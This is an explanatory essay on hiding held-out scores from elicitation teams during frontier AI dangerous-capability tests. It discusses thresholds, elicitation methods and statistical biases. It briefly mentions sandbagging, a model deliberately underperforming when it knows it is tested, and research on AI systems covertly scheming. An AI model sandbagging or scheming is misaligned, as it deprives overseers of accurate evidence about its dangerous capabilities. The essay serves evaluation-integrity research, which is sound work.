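# Blinding evaluators to threshold-relevant results in frontier AI capability testing

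## What would it mean to blind an AI capability test?

A frontier capability test is meant to show whether a new AI model can do something dangerous. "Frontier" models are those near or beyond the best that already exist. The dangers are mostly large ones: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI research that runs without people. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

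*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, covers the common types of test. The least demanding compares a new model with an older one on standard question sets and takes days. Another checks for particular skills, such as troubleshooting in a virology laboratory, whose absence experts believe holds would-be attackers back. It can take a couple of weeks when a model is close to a level of concern. The most elaborate has novices act out a large part of an attack with safe stand-ins, some with the model's help and some without.

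### What a threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's policy or in a rule, that triggers safeguards or limits on a model's use. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published policies based on such levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

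Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, and it substantially revised the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. But such policies have also become a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices correspond to the Californian and European requirements.

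A recent case illustrates the stakes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its Critical level in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, Astra. That level means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra wherever stricter security controls were not yet in place, and it extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

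On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, summarised in its *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. A finding of this kind can disrupt a company's release plans, and the people who run the tests almost certainly know that.

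OpenAI based its verdict on several benchmarks and on assessments by experts, who saw Astra build a working attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the machine underneath. Anyone who watched that attack had learned most of what there was to learn without seeing a score. So a threshold-relevant result here means any score or observation from which someone could tell which side of a capability threshold the model falls on.

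### Why the score depends on effort

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The elicitation team may rewrite the prompts, give the model tools, or improve the agent software that passes on the model's commands and manages its memory. They may also allow the model more computing time or train it further. They decide when the work is finished.

Evaluators work to improve a model's score because the danger lies in what somebody could later get the model to do. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, points out in its guidelines (2024) that a thief might retrain a stolen model, and that many people will try many different approaches with a widely used one. Testing the model only as it came would miss what these people could get it to do. In a companion protocol, METR offers the rule of thumb that evaluators have more to do if another team could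 rapidly and predictably improve the model's score.

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games, show how much the effort matters. The games don't involve weapons or hacking, but the mechanism is the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8%. Staff at the company found this odd and looked through some of the attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the software around the model. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The staff changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it.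 The score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

Astra's results, a few weeks later, differed even more between setups. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported a best score of 62.7% with the plain software that it gives every model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. With the plain software, the score also varied widely with the setting for how long the model reasons, from 54.8% at "high" to 38.6% at "medium" and 17.5% at "low". It was 35.2% at "none", so more reasoning does not always help. If a rule had set a threshold of 50% on this test, the reasoning setting alone could have put the same model above or below it.

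Reporting both kinds of score can make sense when the purpose is to compare models, and ARC Prize now does so. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is the one to worry about, so METR tells evaluators to use the best-performing version of the model and its software that they have.

### What is hidden, from whom, and until when

Testers who make a serious effort to elicit a model's capabilities often divide their tasks into a development split and a held-out split. The elicitation team may see everything in the development split and tune on it freely. The held-out tasks are kept back from tuning, and the score on them is the one the developer compares with the threshold. METR's procedure is broadly similar. After a point called the freeze, the model version, the agent software, the scoring rules and the list of excluded tasks may not change.

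Blinding means keeping specific information from a specific person until a specific time. A proposal to blind a test is incomplete unless it states all three, and people in AI testing choose them in at least five different ways.

| Hidden information | From whom | Until when | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score on the held-out split | The elicitation team | The freeze | To stop the result from steering choices about the test |
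| Which model produced an answer | The graders | All the grades are in | To stop graders from favouring or marking down a model they know |
| The test questions | The developer | The test goes out of use | To stop the developer from training or tuning on them |
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | An outside evaluator | Usually for good | To protect against theft and leaks |
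| The fact that this is a test | The model | The test is over, or for good | To see how the model behaves when it does not take itself to be under test |

Hiding a test's questions is a familiar practice that is easily confused with hiding its scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier round of the ARC puzzles, reports top scores only for tasks that are wholly or partly private. One reason is overfitting, meaning tuning so close to particular tasks that the gains do not carry over to others. The other is contamination, where test material gets into a model's training data. OpenAI had the same concern about Astra, which scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, so the company built a new set of 20 flaws that had come to light more recently. These measures do not hide the scores, so a developer who has never read the questions can still see the results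 of each run and adjust the agent software in response.

The other arrangements address other concerns. Hiding a model's identity from graders is useful when people mark long written answers by judgement, but much less so when a program checks whether the model got into a server. It resembles the blinding in controlled trials with human participants, which the Frontier Model Forum briefly mentions as a candidate practice. Hiding the weights protects the developer's property but does not address bias from an evaluator's hopes. Hiding the test from the model addresses the possibility that the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and which has no counterpart in most sciences.

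One test can combine several of these, and the usual labels do little to distinguish them. For instance, a Google DeepMind pilot is called "double-blind", but the term alone doesn't make clear who cannot see what. From here on, "blinding" without a qualifier means hiding the held-out score from the elicitation team until the freeze.

Blinding is an old idea in other fields. Particle physicists often add a secret offset to the quantity they are measuring, or mask the part of the data where a discovery would show up, and reveal what they hid only after they have fixed their analysis. In many clinical trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug and who the placebo. Researchers in both fields worry less about fraud than about honest people whose small judgement calls lean towards the answer they expect.

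### The puzzle, and an example with numbers

This precedent is hard to apply to AI testing. A physicist whose data carry a secret offset can still look for faults in the detector, because the offset doesn't hide most of them. An elicitation team looks for faults by watching the model fail at tasks, and the score is calculated from those same failures and the successes. The correction of GPT-5.6 Sol's results began when somebody saw a low number and did not believe it. If nobody at OpenAI had seen the number or the attempts, the results would probably have gone uncorrected.

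In that episode, the low score was unwelcome, so the staff had every reason to look for an explanation. On a test of hacking ability, a low score is convenient because it lets the release go ahead. Seeing it may make a team slower to find it odd and discourage the kind of repair the staff made.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar difficulty with preregistration, in which a team writes down its methods and scoring criteria before it starts. The Forum says this can prevent confirmation bias and keep the team from adjusting the criteria later, but may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover an experiment's limitations only while running it.

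In an invented example that will recur, a developer has 160 hacking tasks from one pool, and a model either solves a task or fails it. The developer randomly assigns 60 tasks to the development split and the other 100 to the held-out split. It sets the threshold at 50% of the held-out tasks, so a model that solves 50 or more needs further safeguards before release. A results custodian, meaning a person or body outside the elicitation team, holds the 100 tasks and their scores. After the freeze, the custodian unblinds the team and the decision-makers by telling them the score.

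This example is simpler than real practice. Astra's case depended on expert judgement as well as benchmarks, and METR would not base a decision on a single percentage alone. Under its protocol, a developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold should track the statistical uncertainty. If the plausible range still includes the threshold, the developer must either run the tasks again or treat the model as above it. The uncertainty in the example is considerable, since the standard error on a sample of 100 tasks is 5 percentage points for a model that would solve about half of all such tasks.

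Suppose the custodian makes a first run on the held-out tasks before the freeze, and the model solves 47. Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. In six of the 53 failures, an attentive reader of the transcript would notice that a bug in the agent software had cut off the task's instructions. METR gives this bug as an example of a spurious failure, one caused by something easily fixed rather than by a lack of ability. If the team fixes the bug and the model then solves three of the six, its score rises to 50, which meets the threshold.

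Someone has to read those transcripts, or the bug will remain and the model will appear weaker than it is. But anyone who reads all 100 can count the successes. While deciding how hard to look for bugs, that person then knows that the score is 47 and that three more solved tasks will delay the release.

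## Why does elicitation need to see results, and which ones?

In the six attempts with cut-off instructions, the bug is obvious from the transcripts, though nobody could identify it from the score. Other failures are harder to judge. A model that gives up halfway may lack the skill, or it may only need a line in its prompt saying how much of its budget remains. METR's March 2024 guidelines are largely a method for telling such cases apart.

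METR wants the final score to show what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluators do all of it. So the evaluators put in a basic effort, look at how the model still fails, and handle each failure according to how easily somebody else could fix it.

### METR's procedure

The evaluators begin by training the model at least a little to follow instructions and use tools. They give it a command line, room to reason before it acts, and a way to keep track of a long task. If it then handles tools or instructions noticeably worse than earlier models did, they still have basic work to do.

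Next they tune on the development split. They look for the most important causes of failure, try to remove them, and run the tasks again. They may stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and addressed all other major types of failure, or once they have addressed the five biggest causes and new types of failure are emerging. Neither condition depends on the score.

METR sorts failures into three classes. One is spurious failures, such as the cut-off instructions, which the same simple fix corrects on almost any task. Refusals on ethical grounds also count as spurious, since a little further training would probably remove them. METR suggests that an attentive person without subject expertise should be able to spot and correct spurious failures, and that these failures should recur, mostly in the same direction.

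A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and the evaluators cannot tell whether more work would help.

Tradeoffs are failures with an easy fix that could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, a model might check every step so carefully that it uses up its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others.

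After tuning, the evaluators run the model on the held-out tasks and review every failure. They still repair spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the problem and letting the attempt continue, or counting the attempt as a success. They leave real failures alone, because working on them would amount to tuning on the held-out tasks. They handle each type of tradeoff as they decided during tuning, either patching it wherever it appears or, if they tried to cure it on the development tasks, counting any remaining cases as real failures.

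### Where the procedure collides with a blind

METR's repairs start with reading the failed held-out attempts. A team that reads them before the freeze learns the score, but a team that waits until afterwards can't fix the software without breaking the freeze. METR also asks for a written description of why the model failed each one. In the invented example that means 53 descriptions, and their number alone reveals the score.

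The choice between the permitted repairs can also decide whether the model reaches the threshold. With 47 tasks solved and six attempts cut off, the model reaches it either way, because rerunning the six brings the score to 50 and counting them as successes brings it to 53. If the first run had given 45, rerunning would have brought the score to 48, below the threshold, and counting would have brought it to 51, above the threshold. An evaluator who knows the first total can see that counting the six would delay the release and that rerunning them might not.

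METR's safeguards limit this discretion. Evaluators may not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. The rule is stricter for tasks that the model seems to have passed because of a flaw in the test. Evaluators should alter and rerun those tasks only if there is a clear bug, or if a new attempt by humans shows that the task has become significantly easier.

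A third party can also review the transcripts and confirm that every failure has been explained and legitimately counts as a failure. Finally, the team declares that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tests this claim by trying to find one.

The rule against lowering the total doesn't address a bug that nobody looked for, because leaving a failure in the results is not an exclusion. The outside review could catch the bug, but only if the reviewer reads the failed attempts as carefully as the team should have. The rule also requires someone to know the total before and after each change, though that person need not be on the elicitation team.

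### What evaluators have used since

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested experimentally whether the three classes are natural groupings.

METR has since used a similar sequence many times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. For each model, the staff choose the agent software on a small development set and repair spurious failures there. They then make six attempts at each task in a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 attempts in all. These should take a day, but the staff often restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, and several people settle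 any changes to the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR therefore still makes repairs at test time, though it doesn't report sorting every failure into its three classes.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) describes a small repair of this kind. A researcher compared METR's standard agent software with two commercial coding agents. Where a commercial agent did much worse than the standard software on a task, the researcher read the transcripts and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. The researcher then rescored those attempts. The researcher found the fault by looking at wide gaps on particular tasks, without using the overall result.

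Other evaluators have adopted parts of the approach. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a checklist for researchers that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot, keeping test material from leaking into tuning and fixing "egregious failures". NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international group of AI institutes, still refers readers to METR's example protocol for matters specific to testing agents.

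### How far effort moves scores

Elicitation does more than fix bugs. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a model without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small open model, and 90 hacking tasks from a competition for high-school students, 54 for development and 36 for testing. The attacker could allow more attempts at a task or more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, train it on its own successful solutions, or have it redesign the agent's workflow. With eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point.

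Newer models also gain from more effort, but the gain varies by task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The models all used the same agent software and made ten attempts at each task. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. Both averages have margins of error of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On two sets of software tasks and a set of medical questions, larger budgets added 1.3 points or less.

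McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer, which raised scores on all five tests by 6 to 17 points. Part of that gain comes simply from counting each model's best answer. But an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked has the same advantage.

Changing the agent software produces a similar spread in scores. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote agent software for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model's accuracy was 71.1% when Opus wrote the software at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6% at its highest, and more than half of the gain came with the first step up from the lowest. Some gains of this sort may come from extra computing. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several kinds of agent software on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and the higher-scoring versions also used more computing, though the comparison does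 not show which caused which.

METR's comparison, by contrast, found no significant difference. It used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have long since overtaken. When METR resampled its data, the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex beat the plain software in 50.7% and 14.5% of samples, respectively. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, help explain the difference. They tested models on machine-learning competitions, changing one part of the setup at a time while holding the model, hardware and time fixed. By far the largest gain came from letting the model run code and edit files directly, instead of only writing a solution and waiting for the error message. After that, cleverer search strategies and teams of helper agents brought no significant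 gain.

One addition even lowered the medal rate. A single agent won a medal in 55.7% of attempts, while three agents working in parallel and messaging each other won one in 33.3%, judged by the submission they chose themselves. The margins of error did not overlap. A team that made this change without checking its effect would have reported the model as much less capable than it was.

So a change to the setup can raise the score by ten points, leave it unchanged or lower it, and evaluators mostly find out which by trying. In the invented example, ten points would take a model from 41 tasks to 51. Experience with older models is only a partial guide, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer ones generally make better use of large budgets. Limits that were adequate for last year's model may therefore be too tight for its successor.

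### What the team needs to know

These studies and METR's procedure suggest roughly the following inventory.

| Information | What it is for | Does the elicitation team need it from the held-out tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Why an attempt failed | Finding bugs, refusals and missing tools | Yes, for faults that appear only there |
| Whether a change helped | Choosing between versions of the setup | No, if the development split is large enough |
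| Whether attempts ran out of tokens or time | Setting the limits | Sometimes |
| Whether the model fails easy tasks | Spotting poor elicitation | Sometimes, but a few transcripts may do |
| The gap between development and held-out scores | Detecting overfitting | No, somebody else can check it |
| The held-out total | Comparing the model with the threshold | No |
| The total's distance from the threshold | Deciding how much more to spend | Not for repairs |

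Elicitation most needs the causes of failure, which can hardly be inferred from the total score. A score of 47 looks the same whether six of the failed attempts were cut off or all 53 failures were real. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at AISI, similarly argues that a pass rate alone does not show whether engineers could get a model to solve more tasks, or how much each additional bit of effort would help. The transcripts contain the causes, but who could read them without learning the score is a separate problem.

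Teams can judge whether a change helped by comparing scores on development tasks with and without it, but they need many tasks. With 60 tasks, an improvement of five percentage points means three more tasks solved, which could easily be luck. METR expects teams to write additional development tasks for this reason.

Brilliantov and colleagues give a rough measure of what agents lose by choosing between solutions without the hidden test score. Their agents produced several solutions to each competition and picked one using their own internal checks. Picking by the hidden score instead would have raised their average standing against human competitors by 6.8 percentile points when they made several independent attempts, and by 1.9 points when they worked in one long session. Some of these gains are noise, because picking the highest of several noisy scores partly selects for luck. An elicitation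 team choosing between setups is in a somewhat similar position, so part of what it would gain by looking at held-out scores would not be real ability.

The overfitting check is hard to blind because it uses the held-out score. METR regards a development score well above the held-out one as a sign that the team has tuned too closely to its own tasks. A team that knows its development score and learns the gap can calculate the held-out score. The results custodian could instead make the comparison after the freeze, when it can no longer influence tuning, but a team that has overfitted would then find out only after the freeze.

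Elicitation can also use some results that no person sees. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, a program checked whether each attempt had succeeded and, if not, had the model try again with a revised prompt. An evaluator could run such a loop on the held-out tasks and keep its outputs sealed.

### Is more effort worth its price?

Budgeting is the hardest case for this inventory. METR designed its protocol to take around a month and cost less than $2 million, and a developer might run ten such evaluations a year. If a capable team cannot improve a model's performance much in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. It adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents may make the improvement easy later.

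A second month of elicitation would be another large expense, and whether it is worthwhile seems to depend on how far the model is from the threshold. A model that solves 12 of the 100 held-out tasks is very unlikely to reach 50. One that solves 80 has already passed the threshold, so more work would not change the decision. If a model solves 47, a few more weeks could settle whether it can reach 50. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described a somewhat similar plan, in which quick automated tests come first and concerning or surprising results trigger slower, more thorough ones.

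An alternative is to measure how fast the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare a model's score at the full token budget with its score at half that budget, and report the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call anything under one point weak remaining growth. By this measure, all ten models they examined on 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. An elicitation team can calculate this rate on its development tasks without seeing any held-out score.

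But the slope alone doesn't show whether more effort is worthwhile, because that also depends on how far the model is from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a model consistently gains five points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If it scores 47, it needs about four times the tokens to reach the threshold. If it scores 12, it needs about 40 million times the tokens, which no one would pay for.

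AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that decides when to end repeat runs without using the distance to the threshold. It stops once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. The rule is the same for high and low estimates, except that the tool needs more data when the success rate is below 1%. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the estimates. Evaluators can use it to judge when they have measured a given setup well enough, but not whether a better setup would be worth building.

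The inventory therefore needs a qualification. Whoever sets the budget may want to know the distance to the threshold, although the people looking for faults do not need it. Separating the two roles is hard, because if the custodian sees a score of 47 and tells the team to carry on for another month, the team can guess why.

A better arrangement would set a rule in advance for how long to work on elicitation, based on the development score. The developer could commit to one month of work, and to a second month if the development score is still rising and is no more than 20 points below the threshold. With 60 development tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 points near the middle of the scale, so a model that scores 12% on those tasks is almost certainly far below 50%, and the team can stop.

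The rule should not let the team stop early because the development score is high. The team has tuned on those tasks, so a model that solves 55% of them might well solve only 47 of the held-out ones, a score at which further work could change the outcome. The developer would therefore sometimes pay for a second month that the held-out score would have shown to be unnecessary. The team would also have a fair idea of how well the model would do on the held-out tasks, because the development tasks come from the same pool.

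## What can go wrong when evaluators know the result?

A team that knows its model has solved 47 of the 100 held-out tasks still has to make decisions, many of which have more than one defensible answer. It can look for more bugs or stop, drop a faulty task or keep it, and accept the score or run the test again. Knowing the score can influence these choices even if nobody cheats. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, an article for scientists, points to psychology experiments in which hope or expectation biased observers who had no great stake in the outcome. Evaluators at an AI company may have a larger stake, since a high score can delay a release by weeks.

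### Stopping, checking and excluding

Suppose the developer in the invented example lets the team see the held-out score after each round of elicitation, and four rounds give 44%, 48%, 51% and 53%. If the team completes all four rounds, it reports 53% and the model needs further safeguards. If it stops after round two, it reports 48% and the release goes ahead. The team may have good reasons for stopping then. Perhaps the remaining failures seemed to reflect real limits in the model, and the month was nearly over. But those reasons probably seem better at 48% than they would at 51%, when stopping no longer avoids the threshold. Somebody has to judge whether the team has addressed the biggest causes of failure, and knowing the score can influence that judgement.

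Scores also vary between rounds partly by chance, so a team that stops at the first score comfortably below the threshold will tend to stop after a round in which the model happened to do badly.

Knowing the score can also make a team check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Suppose a model deserves a score of 50 and gets it, but the score contains ten errors that cancel out. Five failures are spurious, and in five successes the model exploited a flaw in the task. A team that hopes for a low score reads the successes closely and catches four of the five undeserved ones, but it skims the failures and catches only one of the five spurious ones. The corrected score is 47, which is three tasks too low even though every correction was right.

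Exclusions work in a similar way. Suppose a model solves 51 of 100 tasks, including four of the eight that have debatable faults, such as ambiguous instructions. Dropping only the four it solved leaves 47 of 96, or 49%. Dropping only the four it failed leaves 51 of 96, or 53%, and dropping all eight leaves 47 of 92, or 51%. METR's rule against exclusions that lower the total would forbid the 49% but allow the 53%.

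*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many more choices of this kind, including the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of retries, the way software extracts an answer from the model's output, and the measure of success. If each of these five had three reasonable options, a team could run 243 versions of the same test on one model.

### Repeating the test

A model that truly solves 52% of tasks like these should trigger the safeguards, but on a test of 100 tasks it will score below the 50% threshold about 31% of the time. If the team runs two independent tests and reports the lower score, the chance of reporting a score below the threshold rises to 1 − 0.69², or about 52%, because the lower score reaches 50% only if both scores do. With three tests, the chance is 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%.

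If a team reruns a test after every score of 50% or more, up to three runs in total, it is as likely to report a score below 50% as if it had run the test three times and reported the lowest score. Hardly anyone would openly report the lowest of three scores, but selective reruns can happen innocently. A server fault is a good reason to discard a run that scored 53%, but the team may not look for a fault after a run that scored 48%.

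*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) approximates the size of this kind of bias. If scores vary around an average μ with standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores is on average about μ + σ√(2 ln N), and the lowest is the same distance below μ. The formula overstates the effect when N is small. For three tests the true distance is about 0.85σ, so if σ is 5 points, the lowest score averages about 48% for a model whose true average is 52%.

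These figures assume that the tests are independent, for example because each uses fresh tasks. Scores usually vary less when the same tasks are repeated. If the model always solves 40 of 100 tasks, never solves 36, and has an even chance on each of the other 24, its average is still 52. A single run then scores below 50 only about 15% of the time, and the lowest of three runs is below 50 about 39% of the time. The actual variation depends on the model and the tasks, but METR reports that it can be large even when the agent and prompts stay the same.

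METR's protocol removes part of the problem by averaging repeated runs of a task instead of choosing among them. But it also lets a developer repeat the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, and each repetition is another chance for this to happen by luck. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance is 2.5% after one run and rises to about 7% if the developer checks the pooled results after each of five runs.

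METR therefore requires a correction for early stopping but does not specify a method. A simple one is to fix the maximum number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error equally among them. With five looks, each gets 0.5% instead of 2.5%, so the interval has to extend about 2.6 standard errors from the score instead of 2. After the first run of 100 tasks, the model would need a score of 37 or lower to count as below the threshold, compared with 40 without the correction. Even without the correction, an average of 47 would count as below the threshold only after about 11 runs of all the tasks. The correction works only if the team counts every run, including any it started and threw away.

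### When alarming results pay

Some evaluators may gain from a high score. A researcher may want a striking paper, and an outside testing group may attract attention or funding by finding dangers.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from AISI, describes a similar risk in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach language to apes. The ape researchers stood to become famous if they succeeded, and they had few safeguards against bias from their own hopes. When one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed his recordings of sessions with his chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting Nim to make the right signs. This historical analogy doesn't show how much incentives affect AI results today.

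A model with a true success rate of 48% will score 50% or more on a 100-task test about 38% of the time. If it takes three independent tests of this kind, its highest score will be 50% or more about 76% of the time.

Upward bias can be hard to distinguish from good elicitation. Evaluators are supposed to choose the setup that performs best on the development tasks, but if they run the final setup several times on the held-out tasks and report the highest score, that score partly reflects luck. Overestimating a model's capabilities is arguably safer than underestimating them, but it can delay the model needlessly, and repeated false alarms would make later warnings easier to dismiss. METR's rule on exclusions guards only against scores that are too low, whereas blinding doesn't depend on knowing which result the team would prefer.

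### Evidence from leaderboards and language models

Developers who see scores before deciding what to publish can leave out the worse ones. This was possible on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that some developers could test many private variants and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

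To test how much chance alone could change a model's rating, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose the higher rating benefits from noise. LMArena also argued that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper describes the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena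 estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

LMArena's estimate may well be more accurate for the leaderboard. But a capability test doesn't usually have new votes that keep coming in and correct a lucky score. The developer compares the reported score with the threshold and acts on it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) measured how much the choice of setup lets a researcher p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result and reporting only that one. The study tried 11 configurations on 20 language models, varying such things as the prompt, the sampling settings and whether items came singly or in batches. It used two tasks with no true effect to find. In one, the models judged which of 100 peer reviews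 from 2020 were AI-written, although presumably none were. In the other, the models compared the calories in 100 pairs of consecutive daily food logs, where the later day should be lower about half the time.

Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the later day lower in at least 53% of the food-log pairs. This happened in 23 combinations of model and configuration for the reviews and 44 for the food logs. When they applied the same configuration to the next model released, the false effect did not appear in 73.9% of the review cases and 72.7% of the food-log cases.

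Chance could explain much of the food-log result. A hundred coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so a false effect due purely to luck would fail to recur about 69% of the time. The researchers also ran every configuration systematically, which shows how many false results were available but not how often people would pick them. Still, an evaluator who chooses a configuration because of its held-out score risks selecting a false result in the same way.

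### Evidence from medicine

In some clinical trials, blinded assessors and assessors who knew which treatment patients had received judged the same outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies that compared blinded and unblinded people within the same trial, covering 83 trials in total. Estimated treatment effects, expressed as odds ratios, were about 14% more favourable without blinding (95% confidence interval 8% to 19%). Pitre and colleagues have moderate certainty in this finding and describe blinding's overall effects as modest. For scale, lowering the odds of success by 14% would take a model from 52% of tasks solved to about 48%.

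Comparisons between different trials give less consistent results. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, analysed 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference in estimated effects between trials with and without blinding. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.18. But trials that use blinding may differ in other ways from those that don't, which could hide a real effect. Comparisons within the same trial avoid most of this problem, so they deserve more weight. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that trials use blinding.

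Blinding also seems to matter more when outcomes are subjective. An earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found that unblinded assessors had a negligible effect when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, but found clear exaggeration in studies of subjective outcomes. Deciding whether a failed attempt was spurious is also a subjective judgement.

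Caution is also needed in applying these results because an elicitation team both assesses outcomes and decides how to treat the model, much as a doctor decides how to treat a patient. Moustgaard and colleagues again found no average effect of blinding doctors and other healthcare providers on outcomes that depend on their decisions, such as readmission to hospital. The medical evidence is therefore stronger for blinding the people who judge transcripts than for blinding those who improve the setup.

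### No direct measurement yet

No published study appears to have measured how much knowing the score changes the results of dangerous-capability tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates evaluators who come under the influence of the companies they assess, but does not observe real ones. Its main result also reversed when a language model replaced simple rules in the simulation.

The closest experiment in AI safety is probably *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which Gringras (2026) tested six models for properties such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras registered the main study in advance, used blinded scoring, and collected 60,112 scored results. Identifying refusals with a keyword rule instead of a language model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. This shows how much the scoring rule can matter, but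 Gringras did not compare evaluators who knew the results with evaluators who didn't.

Researchers could test this directly by giving several elicitation teams the same model, tasks and budget, and showing the held-out scores to a random half of the teams. Comparing the two groups' final scores would show the effect on elicitation, and an independent review of the teams' exclusions and repairs would show whether one group had checked its results less evenly. The test would be expensive, but a smaller version with cheap tasks might still reveal a large bias.

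### What blinding can and cannot cure

If the elicitation team cannot tell whether its model scored 44% or 53%, it cannot stop eliciting because the score looks safe, choose exclusions that move the score in the direction it prefers, or repeat only the tests with unwelcome results. A plan written in advance could provide some of the same protection.

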